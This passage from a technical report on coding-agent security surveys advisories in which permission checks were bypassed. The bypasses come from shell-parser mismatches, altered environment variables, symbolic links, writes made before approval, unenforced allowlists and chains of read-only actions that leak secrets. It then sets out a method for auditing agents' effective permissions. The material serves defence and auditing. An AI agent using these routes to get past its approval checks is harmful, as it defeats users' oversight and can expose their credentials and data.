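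Both flaws affect every version through 3.54.0. Adding the missing operator to the parser would fix the first, but no such release is likely. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten*, a German-language summary of recent advisories, that the project archived its repository on May 16, 2026, the day after it released 3.54.0. The extension still installs and runs, so an auditor who finds it should recommend a replacement. It would also be worth checking whether Kilo Code, which was built from Roo Code and is still maintained, inherited the parser.

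Cornelißen covers five advisories from October 13 to 16, 2026, and two of them concern the same kind of mismatch. In another Roo Code flaw (CVE-2026-110202), the check removed part of a line as harmless redirection, but bash interpreted that part differently. In Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French AI company Mistral, the parser treated part of a command as plain text, but bash expanded that text into a second command at run time (CVE-2026-109429, severity 8.8). Mistral fixed this in version 2.25.4 on September 12, a month before the advisory.

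Two programs can also interpret a value differently without a shell between them. Anthropic's Agent SDK for Python passed the identifier of a saved session to Claude Code without checking it. Claude Code could read a specially formed identifier as one of its own startup options and launch an MCP server without going through the SDK's permission checks (CVE-2026-96620, rated critical). This affected only applications that accepted session identifiers from outsiders, for instance through a web address. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.121 on July 17 and published the advisory on October 16.

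A common safeguard is to ask the user for approval when the parser can't fully parse a command. Anthropic says Claude Code does this, and also asks about every command longer than 10,000 characters. Asking when parsing fails works only if the parser detects the failure, and Roo Code's parser instead returned a definite but wrong result each time.

### An earlier step changes what an approved command does

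When a shell starts a program, it passes it environment variables, which are named settings the program may read. Some specify another program to use for a subtask, such as displaying long output. A rule that allows a command by name doesn't cover these variables, so changing them can change what the same command does.

Before version 2.3, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw of this kind, listed in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD) as *CVE-2026-22708*. It affected users who let the agent run listed commands automatically. Cursor also ran certain commands built into the shell that weren't on the list and that nobody had approved, and these could set or remove environment variables. When the agent later ran a trusted command, the harness checked the same text as before, but the program could now run an attacker's code. In the notation above, *s* had changed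 while *x* stayed the same.

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains how the first step ran without approval. Lisichkin works at Pillar Security, which reported the flaw. Cursor used a server to check whether each command was an executable program, and the server marked the shell's built-in commands as safe even if the user's allowlist was empty. If the later command was on the allowlist, it ran without a prompt. Otherwise, the user saw an accurate prompt for a routine command, with no sign that the environment had been altered.

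Pillar reported the flaw on August 11, 2025. Cursor described it in September as a "systemic issue" and in January 2026 released a fix that requires approval for any command its server can't classify. According to MITRE's record of the flaw, *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when the record was published.

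Claude Code has narrower checks for the same problem. Anthropic says an allow rule doesn't match a command that starts by setting a variable, unless the variable is on a built-in list of safe ones. In Manual mode, Claude Code also prompts the user about commands that change certain special variables, even if the commands are otherwise read-only. But variables are only part of the state, and a test script that the agent edited earlier can change what a later command does just as much.

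### The prompt names one file and the write reaches another

A symbolic link inside a project can have a harmless name and point to a file anywhere on the disk. If the agent asks to edit the link, and the harness shows the link's name in the approval prompt but writes to the file it points to, the user may approve what looks like a change to a project setting. The agent could then change, for example, a file of commands that run whenever a terminal opens.

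*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on July 8, 2026, reports that six coding agents followed such links out of the project: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. Cursor displayed the link's path in its view of the proposed changes, but when the user clicked Accept, it wrote to the file the link pointed to. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549).

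In Claude Code, Wiz found that the model had noticed the link and identified its real target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. The harness composes the prompt from the tool call, which still contained the link's path. A model better at spotting links wouldn't have helped the user unless it also changed its request or explained the danger where the user would read it.

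Wiz recommends that harnesses follow the link before asking for approval, show where it leads, and warn explicitly if that is outside the project. The link could still change between the approval and the write, so a harness also needs to check again when it opens the file. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 25, 2026, Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse to write to a path that is itself a link and direct the model to the target instead. When a tool opens an approved file, it also confirms that the path still leads to the location that passed the permission check.

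A write can also pass through a linked folder or come from a shell command. In auto mode, if the write would land outside the working folders, Claude Code asks the user and names the real destination, unless an allow rule approves the write. Reviewing the repository afterwards is a poor substitute for these checks because, as The Hacker News points out, the files attackers want are outside the project, so git doesn't list them as changed.

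### The change happens before the prompt appears

Windsurf wrote the agent's edit to disk before displaying its Accept and Reject buttons, so the user was reviewing a change that had already been made. Amazon Q Developer also wrote the edit first and then offered an Undo button. AWS changed this behavior in version 1.69.0 of the language server the product relies on (CVE-2026-12958).

Writing an edit to an ordinary source file before the user approves it may hardly matter, because rejecting the edit restores the old text. But it matters a great deal when another program acts on the file immediately. If the edit gives a stranger a key to log in to the machine, they can use it while the user is still reading the edit, and removing the key later doesn't undo what they did. Wiz's remedy is to delay the write until the user has answered.

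Cursor also saves edits to ordinary workspace files before the user reviews them, by design. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that the agent can change these files without approval, that changes save immediately, and that a project which reloads automatically may run new code before anyone reviews it. Because Cursor documents this behavior, it is better classed as a default grant than as a bypass. But the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons look the same whether they control if a change is saved or only if a saved change is undone, so an auditor can't tell which from the buttons alone.

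### How the six vendors responded to GhostApproval

The table gives the position when Wiz published its findings. Later releases may have changed it.

| Product | What Wiz observed | Vendor's response by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote the change, then offered Undo | Fixed on May 27 in language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | Showed the link's path, wrote to its target | Fixed on June 5 in version 3.0 |
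| Google Antigravity | Showed the link's path, wrote to its target | Fixed on May 22; Google was considering a CVE number |
| Augment | Read and wrote through links with no prompt | Acknowledged on February 24; no fix yet |
| Windsurf | Wrote the change before showing Accept and Reject | Acknowledged on June 23; no fix yet |
| Claude Code | Showed the link's name, not its target | Rejected as outside the threat model |

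The three fixes arrived between 12 and 14 weeks after Wiz's reports, so fully updated installations stayed exposed for about three months. Wiz has some commercial interest in the finding, because it sells a product that detects these attacks and because Google owns it, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions. But The Hacker News reports that another security company, Adversa AI, had published the same pattern in May, in six agents that included Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

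Anthropic turned Wiz down in February and gave its reasons. The user confirms that they trust the folder before a session starts, and in Wiz's scenario they then also approve the edit. Anthropic holds that both decisions belong to the user and that the product isn't meant to protect against a malicious link inside a trusted folder. Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. Someone who sees the name of a project file can't decide whether to change a login file, so the consent is "formally present but substantively empty".

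Anthropic's argument is strongest for people who let an agent run a project's code. If they trust a hostile repository and run its tests, the attacker can execute programs without using a link, so a better edit prompt would do little to protect them. The argument is weaker for someone who trusts a folder enough to open it but reads every prompt and refuses to run anything. That person relies on the edit prompt because trusting the folder doesn't mean approving each action. If the policy requires a person's agreement before the agent writes outside the project, the old behaviour was a bypass, because the person agreed to a different write.

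Anthropic had accepted an earlier flaw involving links as a vulnerability. Claude Code failed to account for symbolic links when it checked deny rules, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829*, and Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120. The two responses are consistent if Anthropic judges such cases by the user's last instruction, because a deny rule had forbidden the access in the earlier case and the user had approved it in the later one.

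The companies also disagree about timing. Anthropic told Wiz on July 7 that, after an internal review, it had shipped a warning about links in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 warn users. Perhaps the first warning didn't cover the case that Wiz tested, but neither company has explained the discrepancy. An auditor who finds a version between 2.1.32 and 2.1.173 should therefore test it with a harmless link.

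### A restriction exists in the settings but not at execution

Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has a "yolo" mode that approves tool calls automatically. Users can also list the tools it may use, down to individual shell commands. Before version 0.39.1, yolo mode ignored limits on individual shell commands, so a setting that permitted one harmless command in effect permitted all of them, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's April 24 advisory. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, and it later received the number CVE-2026-12537 (Corgea, *Gemini CLI*).

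Those exposed included operators who had followed Google's advice to set a strict list of allowed tools for automated jobs that process text from strangers, such as a job that sorts incoming bug reports. An operator could see that list in the settings and reasonably believe it was in force.

According to the same advisory, Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder in unattended runs and loaded configuration and environment variables from it. If the folder held changes proposed by a stranger, those variables could cause Gemini CLI to run the stranger's code. Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI applies the tool list in yolo mode and requires folders to be explicitly trusted, even in unattended runs.

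Google warns that after the update, some existing jobs may fail silently until their owners revise the list. Owners can also set an environment variable to mark a folder as trusted, but doing so only to get a broken job working again restores much of the original risk. Google's GitHub Action normally fetches the newest Gemini CLI, but a job that specifies an older version still has the flaw.

Two of the October advisories also concern trust in a project. Cornelißen reports that versions of JetBrains' Junie CLI before 26.8.3 could run code through an untrusted project's MCP configuration. When a user opened a repository, Z.ai's ZCode immediately connected to every MCP server named in it, which for some kinds of server meant running a command from the repository. The finding concerns version 3.11.2.6792, and the advisory doesn't make clear whether later versions fix the problem. Cornelißen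 objects that these products had no approval to bypass. That is true of their design, but if a user's policy requires a decision before unfamiliar code runs, the code still runs without that decision.

The Hacker News reported in June 2026 that a worm called Miasma planted agent configuration files in a Microsoft Azure repository, so that its code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories in response.

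Restrictions can also fail because of documented behaviour. Anthropic explains that Claude Code accepts a deny rule that names a folder for its search tool but never matches searches against it, so the user has to write the rule for the reading tool instead. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect. On a personal installation without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, an add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. None of these is a flaw in the CVE sense, but any of them could mislead an auditor who assumes that a line in a settings file does what it appears to do.

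### Acceptable decisions combine into a leak

In the remaining form, the harness may judge each action correctly on its own. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, tested automated workflows in repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how an agent reads a stranger's bug report, gets approval for a few commands that appear to be read-only, and posts their output in the public discussion. Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets this way.

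The harness checked whether the command would change anything, and it wouldn't. But the command could read a secret, and the next step published whatever it read, as the workflow normally did. For actions *a* and *b*, the policy may allow E(*a*) and E(*b*) separately but forbid *a* followed by *b*. A function that checks one tool call at a time can't express that rule. Invoice rows leaked through the same kind of sequence in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

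Anthropic paid Meged bounties for the reported routes and patched each one. In the last round, Meged still recovered secrets through a channel that needed no connection to an attacker's server. Meged proposes checking trust again at the point of use. The publishing step should check what the output contains and who will see it, because a label such as "read-only" describes only the command. Removing either the secrets or the public channel from the job would also prevent the leak, whichever command the agent ran.

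Meged found a related problem in Codex. When several stages of a job share a workspace, a later stage can trust context that an earlier stage wrote. The sandbox protects a list of sensitive paths, but the list covers only files someone expected to matter. This account comes from Meged, whose company builds automated attack tools. Help Net Security doesn't give version numbers for the Anthropic or Codex findings. The Gemini finding is easier to verify because Google credits Meged in its advisory.

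### Boundary or convenience

Vendors mostly deny that a command allowlist will stop someone who is trying to get past it, as a security boundary should. In October 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* stated that the company did not consider its allowlist a security control. By May 2026 Cursor called it "not a security guarantee", and in September it described all its automatic-run modes as best-effort guardrails. For VS Code, Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that a command that matches a rule may still have unsafe effects. Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile".

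Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* lists terminal command restrictions among the hard boundaries that work whatever the model suggests, but later says that the allowlist is not a security boundary. One way to reconcile these statements is to count only the default setting, in which Cursor asks for approval of every command, as the boundary. Each allowlist entry is then an exception to it. A busy administrator could easily read the first statement and miss the second.

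By contrast, Google recommends a strict allowlist for jobs that read untrusted text, and it treated the failure to enforce one as a flaw of maximum severity. Even Cursor has fixed allowlist bypasses under CVE numbers, in version 1.3 (NVD's *CVE-2025-54131*) and later in version 2.3. Whatever the documentation calls these lists, users rely on them for protection, and vendors treat their failures as security flaws.

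Suppose a rule is meant to cover downloads from one website, but the agent writes the download command in a form the rule doesn't match. With an allow rule, the user usually gets an unnecessary prompt, but with a deny rule, the command may run. An allow rule becomes dangerous when a command matches its text but does something other than what the rule was meant to allow, as happened in Roo Code and Cursor. A short list of exact commands to allow therefore gives more protection than a long list of commands to refuse, though an altered environment or script can defeat the short list too.

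UT Austin describes deny patterns as guardrails against accidents, which seems about right for allowlists too. Allowlists stop a confused agent from running most commands its user didn't anticipate, but they aren't enough for an agent that reads strangers' text and has access to something worth stealing. Lisichkin would abandon allowlists and let agents run any command in an isolated environment. That would contain the effects of a misread command, but if the agent can still send messages, someone or something has to decide which ones it should send.

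### Why single fixes leave the cause in place

Roo Code's developers fixed its misreadings of commands one at a time, and further flaws were reported. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) records a September 2025 fix to the handling of parameter expansion, in which the shell replaces a variable's name with its value. In November, OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) described another error that let unlisted commands run, fixed in version 3.26.7. In 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-30307* called the allowlist mechanism completely ineffective because it relied on fragile text patterns.

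NVD's *CVE-2026-63108*, from July 2026, describes another flaw involving parameter expansion. Commands could be hidden inside a variable's default value, which the parser replaced with a placeholder before looking for commands. With the two flaws from September and the one from October, Roo Code had seven records in about thirteen months. That count doesn't show that Roo Code was seven times worse than a product with one record, partly because researchers who find one parsing error in a product tend to look for more.

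The failures recur because the harness decides whether to approve a command by predicting its effects from the text. To predict them correctly, it has to reproduce the behaviour of the particular shell on the machine. Shell languages are large, and bash, zsh and PowerShell interpret commands differently. Even a perfect parser wouldn't know what a variable or script would contain by the time the command ran. Each patch removes one difference between the predicted and actual effects, but approval still depends on the prediction.

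Some repairs are more thorough. Claude Code checks that the file it opened is still the one that passed the permission check, so the decision applies to the file it will actually change, whatever name the agent used. Gemini CLI now applies its tool list in the mode that used to skip it. This prevents that kind of mismatch for the list, but Gemini CLI can still misread a command when checking it against the list. A sandbox also restricts the effects an action can have. Combined actions are harder to control because the harness would have to record where information came from and check it again when the agent sends it somewhere.

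Meged thinks that bug bounties hide this difference. A bounty pays for a specific bug, so a company can close each report without fixing the weakness that links them. Meged also learned from each of Anthropic's patches where the boundary had moved, and so where to look next.

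## Listing what an agent may do unasked

The damage a bypass can do depends partly on what the agent could already do without asking, and no single file records that. An agent's effective permissions come from its rules, modes, defaults and credentials, which together often allow effects that are not listed in any one of them.

In the notation introduced for bypasses, *x* is the description of an action that the harness checks, *s* is the state of the machine and E(*x*, *s*) is the effect. Writing *c* for the context of the decision, the auditor is looking for the set

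U = {E(*x*, *s*) : d(*x*, *c*) = allow}

for every *s* and *c* that the agent can bring about through actions that also run unasked. This condition makes it hard to judge grants separately. An automatically approved edit can change *s*, by rewriting a script that a later command runs, or *c*, by adding a rule to a settings file. If U contains an effect for which the policy requires a person's decision or a refusal, the auditor has a finding. Calls that go to a model reviewer belong on a separate list, because the settings don't determine how the reviewer will answer.

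The inventory has seven steps:

1. Find every agent and every place it runs, including unattended jobs.
2. Collect the settings from each layer.
3. Apply the product's order of precedence.
4. Add credentials, connected services and network access.
5. Translate each grant into effects and rank them.
6. Mark the grants that let the agent create further grants.
7. Record an owner, a reason and an expiry date for each grant.

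### Every agent, in every place it runs

The inventory needs a separate entry for each place a developer may use the agent, such as a terminal, an editor or the cloud, because different settings can apply in each. Anthropic explains that Claude Code reads the same settings files in its terminal, editor and desktop versions, but that a cloud session runs on another machine and reads only some of them. The cloud session gets the settings committed to the repository and any that the organization sends from Anthropic's servers. It doesn't get the developer's personal settings files, or a company policy that exists only as a file on staff laptops.

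One machine can also hold several agents. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway to shared scientific computers that installs five coding agents for every user, including Claude Code and Codex. An auditor who checks only the agent that people mention will miss the other four.

Unattended jobs are easy to overlook because nobody sees them run. The auditor can search scheduled tasks, build pipelines and repository workflow files for the commands that start an agent, such as `claude -p` and `codex exec`. The auditor can also compare the agents found with the access keys on the company's model provider account. If a key is in use but belongs to none of those agents, the search has probably missed one.

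Some agents have no permission settings to collect. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls. For an agent like this, the inventory has to start with the accounts its browser is logged in to.

### Settings and the order that combines them

Claude Code takes settings from five levels, from highest to lowest priority: the organization's managed settings, command-line options, the user's local file for the project, the shared project file, and the user's file for all projects. If a setting can have only one value, such as the default mode, Claude Code normally uses the value from the highest level that sets it. A developer who chooses Manual mode in their file for all projects can therefore still start in `acceptEdits` because the shared project file selects it.

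Claude Code combines the allow rules from every settings file, so a rule deleted from the shared file still applies if a developer's local file also contains it. It then checks the combined rules in the usual order of deny, ask and allow. According to Anthropic, a hook that returns "allow" doesn't skip the deny and ask rules.

The University of Vermont guide says that users can't override an administrator's deny rule, but in the sandbox's lists of readable folders, permission to read overrides a ban. A user can therefore give shell commands access to a folder that the administrator had blocked.

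In Claude Code, the `/permissions` command lists every rule with the file it came from. The `/status` command lists the loaded files, but not which file supplied each value. The auditor should run both from the folder where people start their sessions, because Claude Code looks for the shared project file only in that folder. On macOS and Linux, saved approvals usually apply throughout the repository, so a session started in a subfolder can load them without the deny rules that the team committed at the root. Versions before 2.1.211 saved approvals in the starting folder, and newer versions still read those files, so old approvals may still apply in subfolders.

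Errors in a settings file can also remove a restriction. Claude Code displays a dialog about the error in an interactive session, but in a `claude -p` run, Anthropic says, it skips a broken user or project file and continues with the other settings files. A misplaced comma could therefore disable a project's deny rules in a nightly job without anyone noticing. The `claude doctor` command lists the entries that Claude Code rejected.

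These details apply to Claude Code as Anthropic documented it in November 2026. Other products combine their settings differently, so the auditor has to look up the order for each one.

### Credentials, services and the network

The inventory should include credentials because they can permit actions that no setting lists. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account with a token instead of the password. Each token carries scopes that specify which kinds of operation it permits. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers an operation such as starting a transfer, whatever the details of the user's task, so the service can't distinguish the transfer the user wanted from any other that the scope permits. The auditor should record the token's scopes as well as the tools the agent displays.

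Agents also inherit credentials from the account they run under. In the gateway that Thareja and colleagues describe, every agent runs under the user's identity, with a token that lets it submit computing jobs as that user. This ties each job to a person and keeps the agent within that person's rights, but it gives the agent all of those rights from the start. On a developer's laptop, the inherited credentials include cloud profiles, login keys and tokens in environment variables.

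The list should have a separate entry for network access because several tools may provide it. For example, a rule that limits Claude Code's web-fetching tool to one domain doesn't restrict shell commands. Anthropic notes that those commands can still reach any address unless something else blocks them.

Permissions can also combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines this problem in organizations that run several agents. If one agent can copy customer records to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and send mail, the two can together leak records that neither could leak alone. The inventory should therefore list the folders, queues and databases that agents share.

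### Why tool names are a weak guide

Grants usually name tools, while a policy concerns effects, so the auditor has to restate each grant as the effect it allows, such as "send mail to anyone as this developer". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five places where a grant can be too wide: the tools the agent can see, the steps at which it may use them, the arguments it may pass, the data it gets back and the authority it gives a subagent. For example, a rule that allows only a mail server's sending tool restricts the agent to one tool but doesn't limit recipients or attachments.

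A tool's name may reveal little about what the tool does. One of the test tools in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), `process_org_chart_realignment`, changes the manager an employee reports to and copies the change to the main employee database. Someone who read only the name might expect it to redraw a chart.

Yan tested how well a language model can identify what tools do from their descriptions. Yan selected 120 tools, many of them ambiguous or high-stakes, from 538 on 36 MCP servers. Three people labelled each tool by the actions it can take (such as reading, deleting, sending or spending), the sensitivity of its data, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, had the same information as the people: each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs.

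Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model chose exactly the same set of actions as the people for 69.0% of the test tools, and the same main action for 90.0%. For the 21% in between, it got the main action right but missed a secondary one or added one that didn't belong. Missing a secondary action can matter a great deal to an audit, for instance if a tool mainly looks up records but can also send them to someone.

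The model had more information than a tool's name. Keyword matching, which looked for words such as "delete" in the name or description, is closer to what an auditor does when skimming a list of tools. Across all 120 tools, keyword matching found the exact set of actions for 43.3% and the main action for 78.3%, compared with 72.5% and 90.0% for the model.

Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. With the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Referring low-confidence labels to the user reduced the 14% only to 11%, because most of the wrong labels were high-confidence. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of them varied between runs.

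An ordinary collection of tools might be easier to label than this one. But the people judged the descriptions too, and nobody ran the tools or read their code, so the results measure agreement about what the descriptions imply. A label also can't separate harmless calls from harmful ones when one tool can make both. For example, a tool that runs any database query has the same label whether a call reads one row or deletes a table. If a tool can reach something valuable, the auditor should read its code or try it on dummy data.

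### Grants that create grants, and the people responsible

Some grants let the agent expand what it may do unasked. The auditor should mark any grant that lets the agent run arbitrary code, write to settings files, change a script that another rule approves, create credentials or roles, or start another agent or a scheduled job. Such a grant is as broad as the broadest permission the agent could create with it.

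Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most permission changes without a restart. If an approved script adds an allow rule, the agent may be able to use it a few moments later in the same session.

A grant also needs an owner who can explain it. Claude Code's settings files don't accept comments, so the reason for a rule has to go in a separate register. Git shows who added a rule to a committed file and when, but a user's local file usually has no such history, so the auditor has to ask. The owner should be someone who will notice when the reason no longer applies, and the expiry date should be based on that reason, for example the end of a migration. The date has no effect unless somebody checks the register and deletes the rule.

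### An invented team and its six entries

An example team of eight developers maintains an online shop written in Python. They use Claude Code in the terminal on macOS, trust their repository and leave the sandbox off. Each laptop holds a cloud credential that can deploy the shop. Every night, a job on a build server reads new bug reports from customers and proposes fixes, using a similar credential. Under the team's policy, agents may change project files freely, a person must decide before anything leaves the company, and no agent may deploy to production.

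The derivation assumes the following rules:

- Deny rules come first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and then the permission mode.
- Rules from different files combine, while the highest level decides the default mode.
- Shell rules match the text of a command, not what it does.
- Deny rules also apply in bypass mode.
- Managed settings apply only on machines that receive them, which here means the laptops.

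| Entry | Where it is stored | What its owner meant | What it permits together with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow `Bash(black src)`, a code formatter | Shared project file | Tidy the source code | The same, as long as nobody has altered the formatter |
| Allow `Bash(python *)` | Shared project file | Run the team's scripts | Any code, with the developer's files, network access and credentials |
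| `acceptEdits` as the default mode | Shared project file | Edit source code freely | Change or delete project files, including scripts that other rules run |
| "Always allow" for every tool of the mail connector | One developer's settings | Look up customer complaints | Read, send and delete mail as that developer, with any file attached |
| Deny `Bash(deploy production *)` | Managed settings on laptops | Keep agents from deploying | Blocks that command on laptops, but not a script with the same effect |
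| Nightly job in bypass mode | Start command on the build server | Propose fixes for bugs | Nearly anything the server's account and credential permit, including deployment |

On the laptops, the rule allowing Python scripts lets an agent get around the deployment ban. When the agent proposes a Python script, the harness finds no matching deny or ask rule, then finds the allow rule and runs the script. The script can start a deployment, and the cloud provider accepts it because the developer's credential is valid. The ban still stops an agent that tries to deploy in the usual way.

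The nightly job doesn't need a script to deploy. Nobody installed the managed settings on the build server, so the harness has no ban to apply, and bypass mode approves the deployment command directly. The job also reads text from strangers, so it is where a prompt injection is most likely to cause a deployment.

The mail rule breaks the requirement that a person decide before anything leaves the company. Its owner wanted the agent to search for complaints, but the rule covers every tool on the server, including the one that sends mail. The agent can use Python to read any file the developer can, so a message could contain source code or an access token. A prompt injection could arrive through the same connector that the agent then uses to send the data out.

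The auditor can find which entries make an effect possible by removing one at a time and deriving U again. Removing the Python rule closes the deployment route through scripts on the laptops but leaves a smaller gap. If the formatter is installed inside the project folder, the agent can edit files there without approval and so may be able to rewrite the program that the formatter rule starts. The agent can also still deploy through the nightly job. All these routes depend on a deployment credential within the agent's reach, which none of the six entries mentions.

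If a developer switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends the Python rule and a model reviewer approves or blocks scripts instead, so the inventory needs a separate result for each mode that people use. The Python rule and the nightly job are also marked as grants that can create further grants, because either could add rules to a settings file.

### Ranking the effects

A real inventory may contain hundreds of effects, so the auditor has to decide which to examine first. When Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions, it used a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The scale is convenient, but one number combines how permanent the harm is with how far it spreads. For an inventory it is more informative to give each effect three grades, from 0 to 2:

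- **Reversibility.** 0 if someone can undo the effect quickly and completely, 1 if repair takes work or is only partial, 2 if nobody can undo it.
- **Reach.** 0 if it stays in the user's own environment, 1 if it affects colleagues or shared systems, 2 if it affects customers, the public or money.
- **Data.** 0 if it involves only public data, 1 for internal data, 2 for credentials or for personal, financial or health data.

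The invented team's main effects would then look like this:

| Effect | Reversibility | Reach | Data | Entries that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail with private files attached | 2 | 2 | 2 | Mail rule with Python rule |
| Deploy to production | 1 | 2 | 2 | Python rule; nightly job |
| Read stored credentials | 1 | 0 | 2 | Python rule; nightly job |
| Delete uncommitted work | 2 | 0 | 1 | Free edits; Python rule |
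| Reformat source code | 0 | 0 | 1 | Formatter rule |

One effect clearly outranks another if it scores at least as high on every grade and higher on at least one. Sending mail outranks everything else in the table, and reformatting comes last. Deleting uncommitted work and deploying to production have no fixed order, because the deletion is permanent but local, while the deployment affects customers but the team can roll it back. Adding up the grades would put deployment ahead by 5 to 3, which assumes that a point of reach matters as much as a point of reversibility. Most teams would probably agree with the result, but it is still better for the owner to choose the order and record the reason, because a total doesn't show the assumption behind it.

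Single scales hide such choices in practice too. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the levels from 1 to 4 that Microsoft assigns to permissions for Microsoft Graph, its interface to company mail, files and accounts. Two permissions each allow an application to list and create permission grants. One reaches 355 of the interface's endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) and the other reaches 11, but Microsoft puts both at level 4, so an auditor who sorted by level would see no difference between them.

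### How MiniScope searches for the smallest set of privileges

After establishing what a grant permits, the auditor can ask how much of it the task needs, because agents use permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that computes the smallest set of OAuth scopes for a task. The system starts with a service's public documentation, which lists the methods (individual operations such as reading a message) that each scope authorizes. If one scope authorizes everything another does, the system places it above the other in a hierarchy. The hierarchy sometimes contradicts the scopes' names. In Google Calendar, for example, permission to read public events authorizes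 more methods than permission to read events.

The agent then submits a plan that lists the methods it intends to call. For each scope *v*, MiniScope sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and solves this problem:

minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

so that, for every call in the plan, Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 over the scopes that authorize that call.

The constraint ensures that at least one selected scope covers each call. Each scope carries a penalty based on the number of methods it authorizes, so the solver tends to choose narrow scopes. This is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, and the instances are small enough to solve quickly.

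Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can authorize more methods than picking scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan makes two calls. Scope A authorizes the first call and two other methods, scope B authorizes the second call and two different methods, and scope C authorizes both calls and two further methods. Picking separately gives A and B, which together authorize six methods, while C authorizes only four. Methods often have several possible scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can each be authorized by more than one route through the hierarchy.

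When a task needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope asks the user to allow them once, for the session or permanently. It keeps the account's real credentials away from the agent, checks every call against the granted scopes and forwards only those that fit, so the model can't use persuasion to bypass the check. For the invented team, if a plan only searched mail, MiniScope would request read access, and the connector would have no permission to send.

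Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models given the same documentation and plan. Commercial models chose an optimal set in 70% to 83% of cases, and open-source models in 20% to 34%. A set counted as optimal if it scored as well as MiniScope's own answer on the quantity the solver minimizes. The requests were synthetic but covered ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom.

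The solver can also be used to audit existing connections. The researchers collected the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested, computed the minimum each connector's tools needed, and found six connectors that requested more than that. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that authorized 50 methods when its tools needed 32. Those scopes allowed it to change and delete mail, although the interface advertised only reading. The paper dates from December 2025, and the companies may have changed their connectors since.

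A task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. Xu derived tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and looked for those with several minimal grants, none of which contains another. He found them in about 30% to 33% of the Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of access, and in 3.2% of the tasks built from Google's resources. For example, an application can read the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service with a scope that covers 286 methods and allows changes, or with a read-only scope that covers 565 methods across more services. A solver that minimizes the number of methods selects the first, but an auditor worried about damage might prefer the second. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

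The cost model can also be misleading when scopes overlap. Suppose two narrow scopes each authorize four methods and share three, so together they authorize five. If the solver adds their costs, it gets eight and will choose a single broader scope that authorizes six. An auditor should therefore compare the methods each set of scopes permits instead of relying on the total cost.

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan, which may be wrong. If a prompt injection adds a deletion to the plan, the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan includes permission to delete, and the user has to notice it in the permission request. Once the user has granted a scope, MiniScope doesn't stop the agent from making a different call within it, such as sending the right kind of message to the wrong person. It also assumes that each tool works as specified.

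### Hidden behaviour, unknown flaws and later changes

The whole inventory depends on each tool doing only what its description says. A tool may do something that its description omits, and the operator of a remote MCP server can change a tool's code without changing its name. The auditor's list of effects will then be wrong even if every setting on it is accurate. Observing the tool on a test account can reveal some hidden effects, but not those that occur only in particular circumstances.

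The inventory also assumes that the harness enforces its settings correctly. Because of the flaws in Gemini CLI's yolo mode and Cursor's allowlist, an auditor who read the settings correctly would still have produced the wrong U. The auditor can reduce this risk by recording the product's version, checking it against published advisories and trying a few harmless calls that the settings should block.

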